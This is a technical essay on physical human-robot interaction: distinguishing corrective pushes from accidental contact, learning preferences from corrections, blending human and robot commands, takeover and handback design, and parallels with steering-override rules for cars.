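A robot could ask for consent once per wash and give the person an easy way to stop it. That seems closer to what a good human carer does than asking before each stroke of a sponge, which would be unworkable. Whether an action is reversible is also an incomplete guide to whether it needs separate consent. Haklidir counts opening a door as reversible, but closing it again doesn't undo the exposure of someone who was undressed in the bathroom. A standing permission to open doors would need an exception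 for the bathroom door.

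## How can a robot tell a correction from an accidental bump, and what should it learn?

When someone pushes a robot's arm aside, they may be objecting to what it is doing, showing it a better route, or just reaching past it for the salt. The robot should change how it does the rest of its task only if the person meant to correct it.

### Every push as a disturbance

Engineers have traditionally treated an outside force on a robot as a disturbance. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways a robot can respond to such a force. It can resist the force to stay on its path, go limp so that the person can move it freely, or, most commonly, yield like a spring. In all three cases, the robot returns to its original path once the person lets go.

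Returning to the planned path is the right response to an accident. If somebody knocks a welding robot with an elbow, it should still finish the weld where the engineer planned it. But if a person pushes the robot because its path is wrong, it goes back to the path she objected to. If it is carrying a cup of coffee higher than she wants, she has to keep pressing down the whole way, and do it again for the next cup.

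### Detecting a contact

A robot has to detect a push before it can interpret it. *TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) does this using the torque, or twisting force, in each joint of the arm. The software calculates the torque that the arm's own weight and movement should require, and subtracts it from the measured torque. If a shoulder joint measures 22 newton-metres and the calculated torque is 17, something outside the arm probably accounts for the other 5.

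Sensor noise and calculation errors also leave a remainder. The software therefore averages the remainder over recent readings and registers a contact only when the average has stayed above a threshold for several readings in a row.

The joint readings also indicate roughly where the contact is. A push on the forearm twists the shoulder and elbow but not the wrist, which is farther out. The software finds the outermost joint with a clear remainder, then searches the part of the arm just beyond that joint for the point and force that best fit the readings. It assumes a single contact, so its estimate could be wrong if someone grabs the arm with both hands.

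### Sharp knocks and slow pushes

A collision usually produces a sudden spike in torque, while a person who means to move the arm builds up force more gradually. *Fast reprogramming and adaptive reproduction of contact-rich assembly* describes earlier work that separates the two by how quickly the joint torque changes, or by its frequency content, since a spike contains more high frequencies than a slow push. The software in *A Virtual Sensor for Collision Detection and Distinction with Conventional Industrial Robots* keeps two estimates of the external torque, each with its own threshold. When an operator deliberately dragged the arm, one estimate stayed below its threshold, which helps distinguish a drag from a collision.

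These cues can mislead. A frightened person may shove the arm as abruptly as a collision would, and someone who leans on it while reaching across the table may press slowly and steadily. The direction of the force is ambiguous too, because it opposes the robot's movement both when the robot runs into somebody and when somebody is trying to stop it.

Where a person touches the robot also gives some evidence of whether the contact was deliberate. Mohammadi Amin, Rezayati and colleagues (2020), in *A Mixed-Perception Approach for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration in Industrial Automation*, trained a neural network to distinguish deliberate from accidental contact on two parts of a robot arm, because the force patterns depend on which part a person touches. At each moment, the network receives the position, speed, total torque and estimated outside torque of each of seven joints.

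They also trained a second network to recognise from camera images whether a person is passing by, observing, observing from dangerously close, or working with the robot. A knock from someone walking past is more likely to be an accident. They don't think vision alone is enough, since even a human observer may struggle to tell from images whether a touch was deliberate. They left combining the two networks for later work.

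A robot could also measure the person's muscles. *FMG- and RNN-Based Estimation of Motor Intention of Upper-Limb Motion* describes a sensor band worn on a worker's forearm. The training data were 30 recordings of a worker packing and placing boxes and 30 of the worker touching the robot. The band might suit a factory, but a visitor to someone's home is unlikely to be wearing one.

### What the error rates measure

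Song and colleagues go further and use a network to assign a brief push one of five meanings: guide the arm in some direction, keep a greater distance, slow down, stop, or switch to another target. The network represents the push relative to the robot's direction of travel, so a push against the movement looks the same whichever way the robot is heading. It also uses how well the push lines up with each of two possible targets and where on the arm it landed.

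The network scored 0.904 out of 1 on macro-F1, which is the plain average of its F1 scores for the five meanings. Each F1 score combines the share of real cases the network found with the share of its answers that were right. "Accident" isn't one of the five meanings, so if somebody's hip presses on the arm for long enough, the network has to assign the contact one of the five. The average also doesn't show how often the network missed a "stop".

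*Tactile Gesture Recognition with Built-in Joint Sensors for Industrial Robots* (2025) cites a network that sorted contacts into taps, touches, grabs and slips with 81% accuracy. It also notes that recognition is harder when the arm is in a pose absent from the training data. In *SafePR* (2025), a network classified contacts as either collisions or cases where the robot had trapped something between its parts. With the robot in an unfamiliar pose, the network was right in 80% of the trapping cases and 85% of the collisions. None of these figures measures how often a robot mistakes an accident for a correction.

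The share of a robot's learning that comes from accidents depends on how common accidents are, as well as on its classifier's error rate. Suppose the classifier correctly identifies 90% of corrections and 90% of accidents. If 80 of 100 contacts in a crowded kitchen are accidents, the robot would recognise 18 of the 20 corrections and mistake 8 accidents for corrections, so 8 of the 26 contacts it learns from (31%) would be accidents. In a workshop where 80 of 100 contacts are corrections, it would learn from 74 contacts, of which only 2 (3%) would be accidents.

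### What each mistake costs

According to *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024), a robot might interrupt its movement after an accidental collision but comply with deliberate contact. The robot in the forearm-band study slows down and releases its brakes when the contact is deliberate, and plans an evasive movement when it isn't.

If a robot mistakes a correction for an accident, it stops or moves away while the person is trying to guide it, and they have to try again. This is annoying, and it can be dangerous if they were steering the arm away from somebody. If the robot mistakes an accident for a correction, it may follow the push towards whatever lies in that direction. A robot that learns from corrections may also repeat the mistake long after the contact has ended.

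*Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) points out that a robot may also mistake a person for an object and fail to take the necessary precautions. Many parts of the body are fairly hard, so an elbow can feel like the edge of a table.

The robot has to relieve the pressure on a person within a fraction of a second, whatever caused the contact. It can decide what to learn afterwards, when it has the whole record of the push and may have seen whether the person pushed again. It therefore seems best for the robot to yield even when it has only weak evidence that the push was a correction, but to learn from the push only when that evidence is strong.

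### A push as evidence of what the person wants

Losey and colleagues assume that a person who pushes a robot usually thinks it is doing the task wrong. The robot has a list of path features that might matter to her, such as how high it holds a cup or how far the cup tilts, and it uses her push as evidence of how much each one matters.

The method gives each path a cost, and the robot plans the path with the lowest one:

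cost = *θ*₁ · *Φ*₁ + *θ*₂ · *Φ*₂ + …

Each *Φ* is the total amount of one feature along the path, and each *θ* is the weight the robot currently gives that feature. When someone pushes the arm, the robot responds in three steps.

1. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push:

   *h* = *r* + *μA*⁻¹*u*

Here *r* is the robot's planned path, *h* is the path the person seems to want, and *u* is their push, which is zero except at the moment of contact. The number *μ* sets how far the path bends. The matrix *A* links neighbouring points, so the path bends smoothly instead of jumping at one point.

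2. It compares the features of the two paths and updates each weight:

   new *θ* = old *θ* + *α* · (*Φ*(*r*) − *Φ*(*h*))

The learning rate *α* sets how much the robot learns from one push. If the person's path has less of some feature than the robot's path, the robot raises that feature's weight, because the person seems to want to avoid it.

3. It plans a new path with the new weights.

Losey and colleagues use a reward that the robot maximises, so the sign in their update is reversed. They derive the rule from a model in which people tend to push in ways that improve the path a lot without changing it much. The robot could learn the wrong thing from a person who behaves quite differently.

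With new weights, the robot can apply the correction elsewhere, whereas bending the path alone would correct only the part near the push. For example, if someone pushes it away from one obstacle, it can also keep further away from the next. In a simulation where the person didn't want coffee carried over a laptop, the robot learned to avoid the laptop after four corrections. A robot that only bent its path needed more corrections and more effort from the person.

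The robot still yields like a spring while it learns. In the experiments, it replanned the whole path from the start instead of from wherever the person had pushed it. If it had always replanned from its current position, the person would have felt no resistance, so they couldn't have told by feel whether the new plan matched what they wanted.

### A lesson nobody intended

Suppose the robot is carrying coffee too high. It gives height a weight of 0 and tilt a weight of 1.0, and its learning rate is 0.5. A person presses the arm down. This lowers the height total from 3.0 to 2.0, but she also twists the cup slightly, and the tilt total rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The new weights are:

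- height: 0 + 0.5 × (3.0 − 2.0) = 0.5
- tilt: 1.0 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.9

The robot now prefers her lower path, which has a cost of 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.54, compared with 1.86 for the original. But the robot has also learned that tilting matters less, which nobody intended. After ten pushes with the same side effect, the tilt weight would be zero, and the robot would plan without regard to whether the coffee spilled.

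To avoid this, Losey and colleagues had the robot update only the feature that the push changed most. The push changed height by 1.0 and tilt by 0.2, so the height weight rises to 0.5 and the tilt weight stays at 1.0. If she also wants to change the tilt, she can push again.

This works only if the features have comparable scales. If the designer recorded tilt in units a hundred times smaller, the same push would change the tilt value by 20, and the robot would update tilt instead of height. Losey and colleagues scaled their features to avoid this.

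They also simulated a person who tended to pull the cup towards her body when she tried to lower it. She had to correct the robot at an average of 5.24 time steps when it updated every feature, and 3.56 when it updated one feature at a time.

### What happened with real people

In the first of two user studies by Losey and colleagues, ten people corrected a robot arm as it carried a cup. They had to keep the cup upright, bring it closer to the table, or steer it away from a laptop. Each person worked with a robot that learned from pushes and with one that yielded and then returned to its original path.

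People used significantly less force and spent less time correcting the learning robot, and its paths were closer to the ones they wanted. They rated how well it understood them at 5.10 on a seven-point scale, against 1.70 for the other robot, but didn't find it significantly more predictable. One participant said that after a hard push, it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode".

In the second study, 12 people compared a robot that updated every feature with one that updated a single feature at a time. When both the height and the angle of the cup were wrong, the robot that updated one feature at a time learned better weights. It also made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants felt less need to undo what it had learned.

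When only the height was wrong, the one-at-a-time robot was better at preserving the correct cup angle but worse at learning the height. Perhaps some pushes meant to lower the cup tilted it more than they lowered it, so the robot ignored the change in height. The force people used and the time they spent did not differ significantly between the two methods.

Almost all the participants had technical backgrounds. The researchers told them what to correct and, in the second study, how the robot would learn. The studies didn't test accidental bumps, so they show that learning from corrections helps when contact is deliberate, but not whether a robot can safely learn from every contact in a busy kitchen.

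### Comparing many corrections

A robot with a record of many corrections can look for what they have in common. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a vision-language-action model. A second network learns from people's overrides how they tend to correct a given proposed action and how much their corrections vary in each dimension of movement. The robot then stays close to the corrections where they are consistent and has more freedom where they vary.

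The penalty for departing from the typical correction is the average, over all dimensions, of

(*a* − *h*)² / *σ*²

where *a* is the robot's action in one dimension, *h* is the predicted human correction and *σ* measures how much people's corrections vary. When people plug in a charger, for example, they might agree closely on its sideways position but not on its height during the approach. A departure of 2 millimetres counts as 4 if *σ* is 1 millimetre, but only 0.25 if *σ* is 4 millimetres.

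This method succeeded 91.2% of the time across three real tasks and one simulated one. RLT, an earlier method that also learns from corrections but doesn't distinguish between dimensions this way, succeeded 57.5% of the time with the same amount of training data collected on the task. The two methods also store corrections differently, so the treatment of variation may not explain the whole gap.

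Consistent corrections aren't necessarily intentional, either. The simulated person who kept pulling the cup towards her body made much the same mistake each time, and a robot that used consistency to judge intent could learn that mistake as a preference.

### Corrections that make sense only together

A person correcting a robot sometimes has to make one thing worse to make another better. In *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021) had two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries to the wrong place on a table. Participants could push only one arm at a time, so the first push moved that arm the right way but squeezed or stretched the bag. A push on the other arm then restored the bag's shape.

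A robot that treats each push separately will learn from the first one that the shape of the bag doesn't matter. Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence under each objective that the person might have:

*D* = Σ *β*^(*K* − *k*) · *R*ₖ − *γ* · Σ *e*ₖ²

Here *K* is the number of pushes so far, and *R*ₖ is how good the path after push *k* is under that objective. *β* gives earlier paths less weight, *e*ₖ is the strength of push *k*, and *γ* sets how much the person's effort counts.

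The robot then compares *D* with the best score anyone could have achieved with the same number of pushes. Even someone who cares about the bag has to squeeze or stretch it a little, because she can't move both arms at once, so a small squeeze is weak evidence that she doesn't care.

Nine people each provided five sequences of corrections. The new method picked the right objective from three options 82% of the time. Looking only at the final path gave 53%, and treating each push separately gave 31%, about the same as guessing. The new method's advantage over the final-path method depended on the task. In an online simulation with 15 people, the two did about equally well when there was only one robot to correct.

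A later push can also compensate for an earlier one. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a person steered a robot around an obstacle that its camera couldn't see. One deliberately strong push moved the path further than necessary, and a downward push then brought it back towards the goal sooner. A robot that interpreted the downward push on its own might conclude that the person wanted it closer to the obstacle.

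### When the robot has no word for the problem

All of these updates to a robot's objective assume that the robot already has the right features. Losey and colleagues gave their robots only two or three, all easy for people to understand. Suppose a robot has features for height and tilt but not for laptops. Someone pushes the cup sideways to keep it from passing over her laptop, and accidentally raises it a little, so the height total goes from 3.0 to 3.1. With a learning rate of 0.5, the robot mistakenly lowers the weight on height by 0.05 and learns nothing about the laptop.

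Updating one feature at a time doesn't help when the person's reason for pushing isn't among the robot's features, because the robot still chooses from the features it has. If someone pushes hard and none of the known features changes much, her reason is probably missing. The robot should then follow her for the moment, leave its weights unchanged and ask what was wrong.

A description of a correction doesn't necessarily give the reason for it. *Dual-Actor Fine-Tuning of VLA Models* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) converts corrections into phrases such as "move to the right" whenever the total movement over five steps exceeds a millimetre. Operators make these corrections with a desktop controller rather than by pushing the arm. The phrases help the robot learn to follow instructions, but "move to the right" leaves out the reason for moving, such as a laptop on the left.

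### Working out the reason for an intervention

*OOPSIERECOVER* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) has people give the reason for their corrections. When a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model is about to fail, a person takes over, corrects the movement, and describes the problem in words, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The person also says what type of correction it is.

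A second model, which processes images and text, then proposes an explanation in the form of a new cost:

cost = gate × (correction + *λ* · task)

The gate is 1 when the correction is relevant and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures the problem, such as how far the mug tilts, and the task term measures progress towards the goal. The number *λ* sets how much progress counts. In this example, the gate would make tilt count only when the robot is putting down the mug.

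The software tests each explanation against what happened. The problem must score higher just before the person took over than while she was correcting it, and high enough before the takeover to have triggered the correction. If an explanation fails either test, the model revises it, up to a fixed number of attempts. When the same problem arises later, the robot generates several possible action chunks, predicts their effects and chooses the one with the lowest score.

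In a simulated task with a coffee mug, the robot using the new method succeeded in 84% of new arrangements after eight corrections. A variant of HG-DAgger, an established method that trains the model to copy people's corrective actions, reached 28%. The paper's text gives eight corrections for this variant too, but a figure caption gives 24. On three tasks with a real robot, the new method completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method.

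The team also tested whether a single correction about a coffee machine's steam handle would carry over to ten new scenes. They steered the robot towards the handle, and each time it recognised the problem and avoided a collision. Ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69% (the lower end of a 95% interval). The test also doesn't show how often the robot would react to a handle that wasn't in its way.

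Much of the method's advantage may come from the person's explanation. A push shows where the person wants the arm to go, and in a few words they can explain why and when that matters. But the new cost terms can only describe where things are, not how hard they press on each other. With this method, the robot could learn to keep a mug away from the steam handle, but not that it was gripping someone's wrist too tightly.

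## What happens when a person takes over from a robot in mid-movement?

A robot in mid-movement is already carrying out commands and often has more queued. When a person intervenes, her command may replace the robot's commands, be combined with them, or run after them, depending on the design. Combining them is common in robot arms that people steer with a joystick.

### A weighted average of two commands

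The usual formula for mixing the commands is

*u* = (1 − *a*) · *u*_human + *a* · *u*_robot

Here *u*_human is the velocity the person commands, *u*_robot is the velocity the robot's software commands, and *u* is the velocity the arm carries out. The blending weight *a* ranges from 0 (full human control) to 1 (full robot control).

The software usually sets *a* according to how confident it is about the person's goal. Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, describe an arm that uses a camera on its wrist to find the objects a person might want. It gives each object a confidence score:

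confidence = 0.3 × agreement + 0.7 × *e*^(−*d*)

Agreement is high when the person steers towards the object and negative when she steers away from it. The distance from the gripper to the object is *d*. The robot heads for the object with the highest score, and *a* increases with that score up to a limit of 0.8. Belsare and colleagues set this limit so that the person always keeps some control.

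She may not keep enough. Suppose *a* is 0.8, the robot commands +0.10 metres per second, and the person wants to go the other way and commands −0.10. The arm moves at

0.2 × (−0.10) + 0.8 × 0.10 = +0.06 metres per second

(The arm in the study was slower, at 5 centimetres per second, but the proportions are the same.) The person has slowed the arm, but it is still moving in the direction she objects to. To hold it still, she would have to command −0.40 metres per second, which is four times the robot's speed in the opposite direction, and her joystick only goes up to 0.10. If both partners have the same top speed, she can reverse the arm only when *a* is below 0.5. Above that, she can influence the movement but not override it.

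Steering away from an object also lowers the robot's confidence, and *a* falls with it. But closeness counts for more than twice as much as agreement. If *d* is in metres and the gripper is 5 centimetres from the wrong bottle, closeness alone contributes 0.67 to the score. Steering at right angles to the bottle leaves the score at 0.67.

In one of the study's tasks, eighteen people had to use the robot to grasp an object that stood behind and between two others. In one condition, the robot confidently predicted the wrong targets because its fixed list of possible targets contained only the two objects in front. It kept switching between them while people tried to steer past. One participant thought the task was impossible and said, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" Participants rated their frustration at 5.28 on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.61 when they steered without help,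 and nobody preferred the version with the fixed list.

According to Belsare and colleagues, people could reach the object against the robot's resistance only because *a* never reached 1. The version that found objects with its camera was far less frustrating, with a score of 2.11. Better guesses make these conflicts rarer, but they don't help the person overcome the robot when it guesses wrong.

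Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021), in *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, propose software that works out which way the arm would move for each possible goal. The robot takes more control when these directions are similar, and the person takes more when they differ, as they do between two objects or in front of an obstacle. This would probably have helped in the task above, since the two wrong targets lay on either side of the right one. It wouldn't help if the software included only one target and that one was wrong. Oh and colleagues tested the method only with simulated users.

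### Letting go of the joystick

A person who is failing to override a robot's movement may let go. In the system with the 0.8 limit, this gives the robot control. The person's command becomes zero, and with *a* at 0.8 the arm speeds up from 6 to 8 centimetres per second.

In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025), by contrast, the formula affects only the direction of the movement. The person sets the speed with the joystick, and the arm stops if she lets go.

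Stopping the robot when the person lets go of the stick seems a much better default, because people let go when they are startled, tired or confused. But someone who wants the robot to finish the job has to keep holding the stick.

Neither design gives the person a true override while *a* is high. An override needs a separate rule that holds *a* at zero, however confident the robot is, once she presses a button or her command has opposed the robot's for, say, half a second.

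### How much control people feel they have

The sense of agency is the feeling that one's own actions are causing what happens. Collier and colleagues measured it in 24 people who used a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object. The researchers set *a* to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 without telling participants which, then asked them to rate statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm."

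Agency ratings fell and the arm took shorter paths as *a* rose from one end of its scale to the other. People lost some of their sense of control even though each task had only one goal and the robot's information about it was always correct.

The researchers suggest tracking this loss during a task by measuring the angle between the direction the person commands and the direction the arm moves. If the person steers left and the robot steers forwards at the same speed, the angle is 45 degrees when *a* is 0.5 and 76 degrees when *a* is 0.8. People tended to rate their agency lower when the angle was larger. The measure takes little computation, and a robot could use it to detect that it has been overriding somebody for several seconds.

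In the second part of the study, participants set *a* themselves with a dial, which they could turn at any time. It started at 0.5 in each of the 192 trials. In 54% of trials the average setting was at or near 0.5, in 20% it was around 1, and in 5% it was 0. In two thirds of the trials, nobody touched the dial during the movement.

Participants may have left the dial alone because steering already kept them busy, as the researchers suspect. Many also couldn't have felt a small change, since most judged two settings to be equal when they differed by 0.1. The result therefore doesn't show that people want an even split. A dial works well for choosing how much help a person generally wants, but poorly for overriding a robot that is about to knock over a glass.

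More than 80% of the participants were 30 or younger, and the researchers warn that the results may not apply to people with disabilities. But Collier and colleagues also describe an earlier three-week study of people with spinal cord injuries. Those participants needed significantly less effort with full autonomy, but at the end they were, on average, more satisfied with manual control.

### People learn to steer the assistance

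Software that guesses a person's goal from her joystick movements usually assumes that she steers as she would without help. *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024) tested this assumption with a computer game in which 24 people used arrow keys to move a spiked ball and pop bubbles. The ball was hard to control because it crossed the window in under a second.

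Each person played without help, with *a* at 0.5, and with *a* at 1. At 1, the keys affected only the software's guess about which bubble the player wanted. Players popped more bubbles at each higher level of help. Without help, they came up with their own tactics, such as moving along diagonals. With *a* at 0.5, many instead aimed roughly at a cluster of bubbles and left the details to the software.

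In a second experiment, people in a public space steered a robot to pick up a cup while the assistance pulled it towards the wrong goals. They still reached the cup, so they must have compensated for the pull.

This kind of compensation can lead the robot to infer the wrong goal. If the arm keeps drifting to the right, a person may aim to the left of her cup to keep the arm on course. Software that assumes she is steering straight towards her goal could infer that she wants whatever is on the left and start helping her reach it. People can often work around bad assistance, but they shouldn't have to, and someone using the robot for the first time won't know how.

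### Movements the robot has already planned

With a learned policy, a person's cue can also arrive too late to affect the current action chunk. If the robot carries out 8 movements at 10 per second before it takes in new sensor data, a raised hand may have no effect for up to 0.8 seconds. At 0.25 metres per second, the arm travels 20 centimetres in that time. If cues come at random moments, the average delay is 0.4 seconds.

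Looking more often is the obvious remedy. The delays below leave out computing time.

| Movements carried out before looking again | Longest delay | Distance at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 8, at 10 per second | 0.8 s | 20 cm |
| 10, at 20 per second | 0.5 s | 12.5 cm |
| 1, at 10 per second | 0.1 s | 2.5 cm |

But looking more often gives up some of the smoothness and computing time that make chunks useful.

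The other remedy is to use the faster controller underneath the policy as a reflex layer, which ignores the policy's commands when a button or force sensor registers an override cue. This is better for a stop or a takeover, because it works no matter how slow the policy is or how wrong its commands are. Looking more often is still useful for redirecting, where the policy has to adjust to what the person wants and continue.

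The reflex layer also has to discard the rest of the chunk, or the arm will go back to the old plan. It has to do the same with any new chunk that the model was computing from images taken before the person took over.

### When the person's hand and the robot's hand do not match

When a person takes over, their command may be very different from what the robot is doing. Suppose a robot hand is holding a drill, and its operator wears a glove that makes the robot's fingers copy hers. She has been watching with her hand open and relaxed. If the robot starts copying her as soon as she takes over, its fingers open and the drill falls.

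*Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) removes this jump by copying the change in the operator's hand instead of its position:

robot's target = robot's position at takeover + (operator's position now − operator's position at takeover)

If the gap between the robot's thumb and finger is 4 centimetres and the operator's is 9, direct copying would open the robot's hand to 9. With the new method, the robot's hand doesn't move until hers does. If she then closes her fingers by 1 centimetre, the robot's gap shrinks to 3. The full method applies this to all five fingers, keeps them from colliding, and helps them pinch accurately.

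The arms work differently. In the mode for small corrections, the software adds the speed of the operator's wrist to the policy's planned movement. When she holds her wrist still, her contribution fades to zero and the arms continue with the policy's plan.

The team tested takeovers on a robot with two arms and two five-fingered hands. Operators made 30 takeovers with each method on each of two tasks, always while the robot was holding something. Direct copying often made the robot drop the tool or release the drill's trigger. The new method reduced the average jump in the finger commands by 99.8% on one task and about 99% on the other, and the robot kept a stable grasp in nearly all trials.

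A separate test measured how well operators could work once they were in control. They picked up and placed small parts in an average of 42.8 seconds, compared with 52.9 with direct copying, and retried a grasp once in ten trials instead of eight times. But they pulled the drill's trigger in only 8 of 10 trials, compared with all 10 with direct copying. The researchers attribute this to the slight mismatch that remains between the two hands, which operators had to get used to without any sense of touch. Only two operators took part, so the times are rough estimates.

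The mismatch causes another problem. If the operator's hand is already fully open, she can't open it further to make the robot let go. She has to disengage, close her hand, take over again and then open it. That's fine for careful work but a nuisance if she needs the robot to let go at once.

The mismatch can also be prevented. In *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026), the operator steers the robot's arms with a second pair of arms. While the robot is in control, both pairs make the same movements, so the operator's pair is already in the right position when she takes over. The sidesticks on the Airbus had no such link.

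When a person takes over by grabbing the robot's arm directly, there is no mismatch between the positions of her hand and the arm, because she is already holding it. The arm can still jump afterwards if it springs back to its planned position.

### Seeing the next movement before it happens

If people could see what a robot was about to do, they could step in before it went wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a headset that shows the operator the gripper's planned path, drawn in the room as two coloured lines that darken towards the end. The lines also show whether the gripper will be open or closed.

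The policy plans 30 movements at 20 per second, so the preview covers the next 1.5 seconds. It makes a new plan every half second and discards what is left of the old one. The operator holds down a trigger to take over and releases it to give control back. While she is in control, the policy keeps planning and the headset keeps showing what the policy would do.

The operator has 1.5 seconds of warning for an error at the end of the path and almost none for one at the beginning. This may be enough if she is watching the path with a finger on the trigger, but someone who needs 1.5 seconds just to notice the warning and decide would be too late. The last second of the path may also change in the next plan, so she will sometimes step in to stop an error that would not have happened.

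The evidence for the preview is mostly indirect, because Jiang and colleagues measured how well robots performed after learning from the corrections, not how many errors the operators prevented. Robots trained on corrections made with the preview made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as robots trained on corrections made without it. This suggests that operators who had the preview tended to step in before the robot made an error. It would be useful to know how often they took over needlessly.

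A visitor without a headset sees none of this. She would need something visible to everyone, such as a light projected onto the table.

### When the robot calls for help

An operator can miss an error even with a preview, particularly if the robot rarely makes errors. In Tang and Zhi's method, the software decides when to hand control to the operator and when to take it back.

The software stores camera images from successful runs, along with the movements that followed. As the robot works, the software finds the stored images most similar to the current view, then checks how similar they are and how closely the robot's planned movements match the ones that worked before. If the scene is familiar but the planned movement isn't, or the reverse, the robot is probably in trouble.

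Tang and Zhi set the cutoffs for a poor score by running the same checks on six successful demonstrations kept out of the training data. The robot gives up control if either of its scores is among the worst 5% seen in those demonstrations twice in a row. It gets control back once both scores have stayed out of the worst 30% twice in a row. The stricter standard for the return keeps control from switching back and forth.

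While the robot is in control, the software compares it only with the part of the record from the same stage of the task. After the operator takes over, the software searches every stage in the record, because she may have finished one of them herself.

In one test, the robot had to open a box. In ten runs, the researchers moved the box by 5 centimetres so that the robot missed the lid. The software called the operator and took control back correctly every time. It never called her in ten normal runs, whereas an earlier method that used a single threshold for both handing over control and taking it back called the operator needlessly in nine of ten. These results are impressive, but ten runs of one task can't rule out a fairly high error rate elsewhere.

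The scores measure whether the robot is doing something that has worked before, which may not be what the person wants. Suppose she takes over because the robot is reaching for her husband's cup instead of hers. If the robot has often picked up his cup successfully, its plan will score well, and the robot will soon get control back and reach for his cup again.

### How likely the person is to step in

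In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) try to work out mathematically when control should pass between a person and a machine that share a goal but never steer at the same time. When the person is in control, the machine gets control only if both agree. When the machine is in control, it can ask the person to take over, or she can override it without being asked.

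The model includes an override propensity, *p*, which is the likelihood that the person overrides the machine when it hasn't asked to hand over control. If the machine has been in control 20 times without asking to hand over, and the person stepped in 6 of those times, the estimate of *p* is 0.3. The number measures what she tends to do, not whether she is allowed to override the machine or is right to.

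Suppose putting the person in control would save an amount *S*, and a takeover costs her *h* in attention and effort. If the machine asks for help, that costs a further *m*. There are three options:

- Leave the machine in control, which saves nothing.
- Rely on the person to override it, which saves *p* · *S* − *h* on average.
- Have the machine ask her to take over, which saves *S* − *h* − *m*.

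With the costs that Banik and Hovakimyan use, *h* is 0.3 and *m* is 0.2. If *p* is 0.7 and *S* is 0.6, relying on the person saves 0.12 and asking her saves 0.10, so the machine needn't ask. If *p* is 0.3 instead, relying on her loses 0.12, and the machine should ask. Relying on her can be the best option only if *p* is above *h* / (*h* + *m*), which is 0.6 here.

This seems a sensible way to think about a tired or distracted person. The machine shouldn't take her failure to step in as a sign that all is well, because she might not have stepped in even if something were wrong. But we can't tell from *p* why she steps in so rarely. She may trust the machine or be unable to reach the controls.

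The evidence comes from a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height, with a simulated person whose *p* the researchers chose. When the model determined who was in control, the total cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the person was always in control and 45.6 when the machine was. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives them as 35% and 47%. No one has yet tested the model with real people.

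### Taking back the steering wheel

Cars are the most familiar machines that people override in mid-movement. A driver using lane-keeping assistance has to be able to overpower the motor that turns the wheel. UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, limits the force this takes to 50 newtons, which is a torque of 9.5 newton-metres on a wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres.

Unlike the blending formula, the limit guarantees that the driver can overrule the software with 50 newtons of force at the rim, however high the software's confidence estimate that it has found the lane. A robot that shares control of a joystick or a box with a person could offer the same guarantee, with a lower limit for people with weak hands.

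The force needed to take over shouldn't be too low either, or a driver who bumps the wheel with a knee would take over by accident. UN Regulation No. 157, for cars that can keep their lane without supervision, requires a threshold that prevents unintentional overrides and takes both force and duration into account. A robot handing an object to a person similarly has to distinguish a tug from an attempt to take the object.

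A driver who can overrule the car may not be ready to steer it. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people resume control in a simulator when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had only been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those who had another task. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds. Some drivers were probably not hurrying, but Regulation No. 157 lets a car begin to stop by itself 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over.

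Steering well takes even longer. *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014), another simulator study, found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in the lane after the automation switched off. They did better when they could predict the switch-off.

A driver who grabs the wheel because she has seen something is at least paying attention, but she may not be when the car prompts her to take over. The same is true of people who take over from robots. If a robot has to hand over halfway through carrying a wardrobe downstairs, it should keep bearing the weight until the person has shown that she is ready, by pulling steadily or saying so.

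### Who decides when the robot starts again?

In the system with the headset, the person decides when the robot starts moving, and she signals this by releasing the trigger. This is quick, and she can check the robot's plan before she lets go. But dropping the controller also releases the trigger, and the robot starts moving at once.

With Tang and Zhi's method, the software determines when control returns to the robot. It checks the robot's plans 30 times per second while the operator is in control and needs only two good results in a row, so it can take over about a thirtieth of a second after the first one. The operator may feel her controls start to move by themselves before she has finished. The quick handover kept the operators' share of the work short, but they had no reason of their own to keep control, as someone who has taken a knife away from a robot would.

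Banik and Hovakimyan's model requires the person and the robot to agree before control changes hands, which comes closest to how two pilots exchange control. Regulation No. 157 leaves the decision to the driver, who must deliberately switch on the automated lane-keeping system before it may become active.

Whether the robot should resume by itself after an override depends on the kind of override. If a robot is helping a person move a box and she pushes it around a chair, she expects the robot to carry on helping as soon as she stops pushing. Having to press a button every time to restart it would be tiresome. The robot should make a new plan from where she left the box and continue.

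If the person has taken over completely, the robot shouldn't start again until she tells it to. It can offer to resume, for example by showing its next movement, but it shouldn't treat her silence as a yes. Saying a word such as "continue" would be an easy way for her to give the load back, as long as the robot takes the weight before it moves.

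## How is a robot stopped, and when is stopping itself dangerous?

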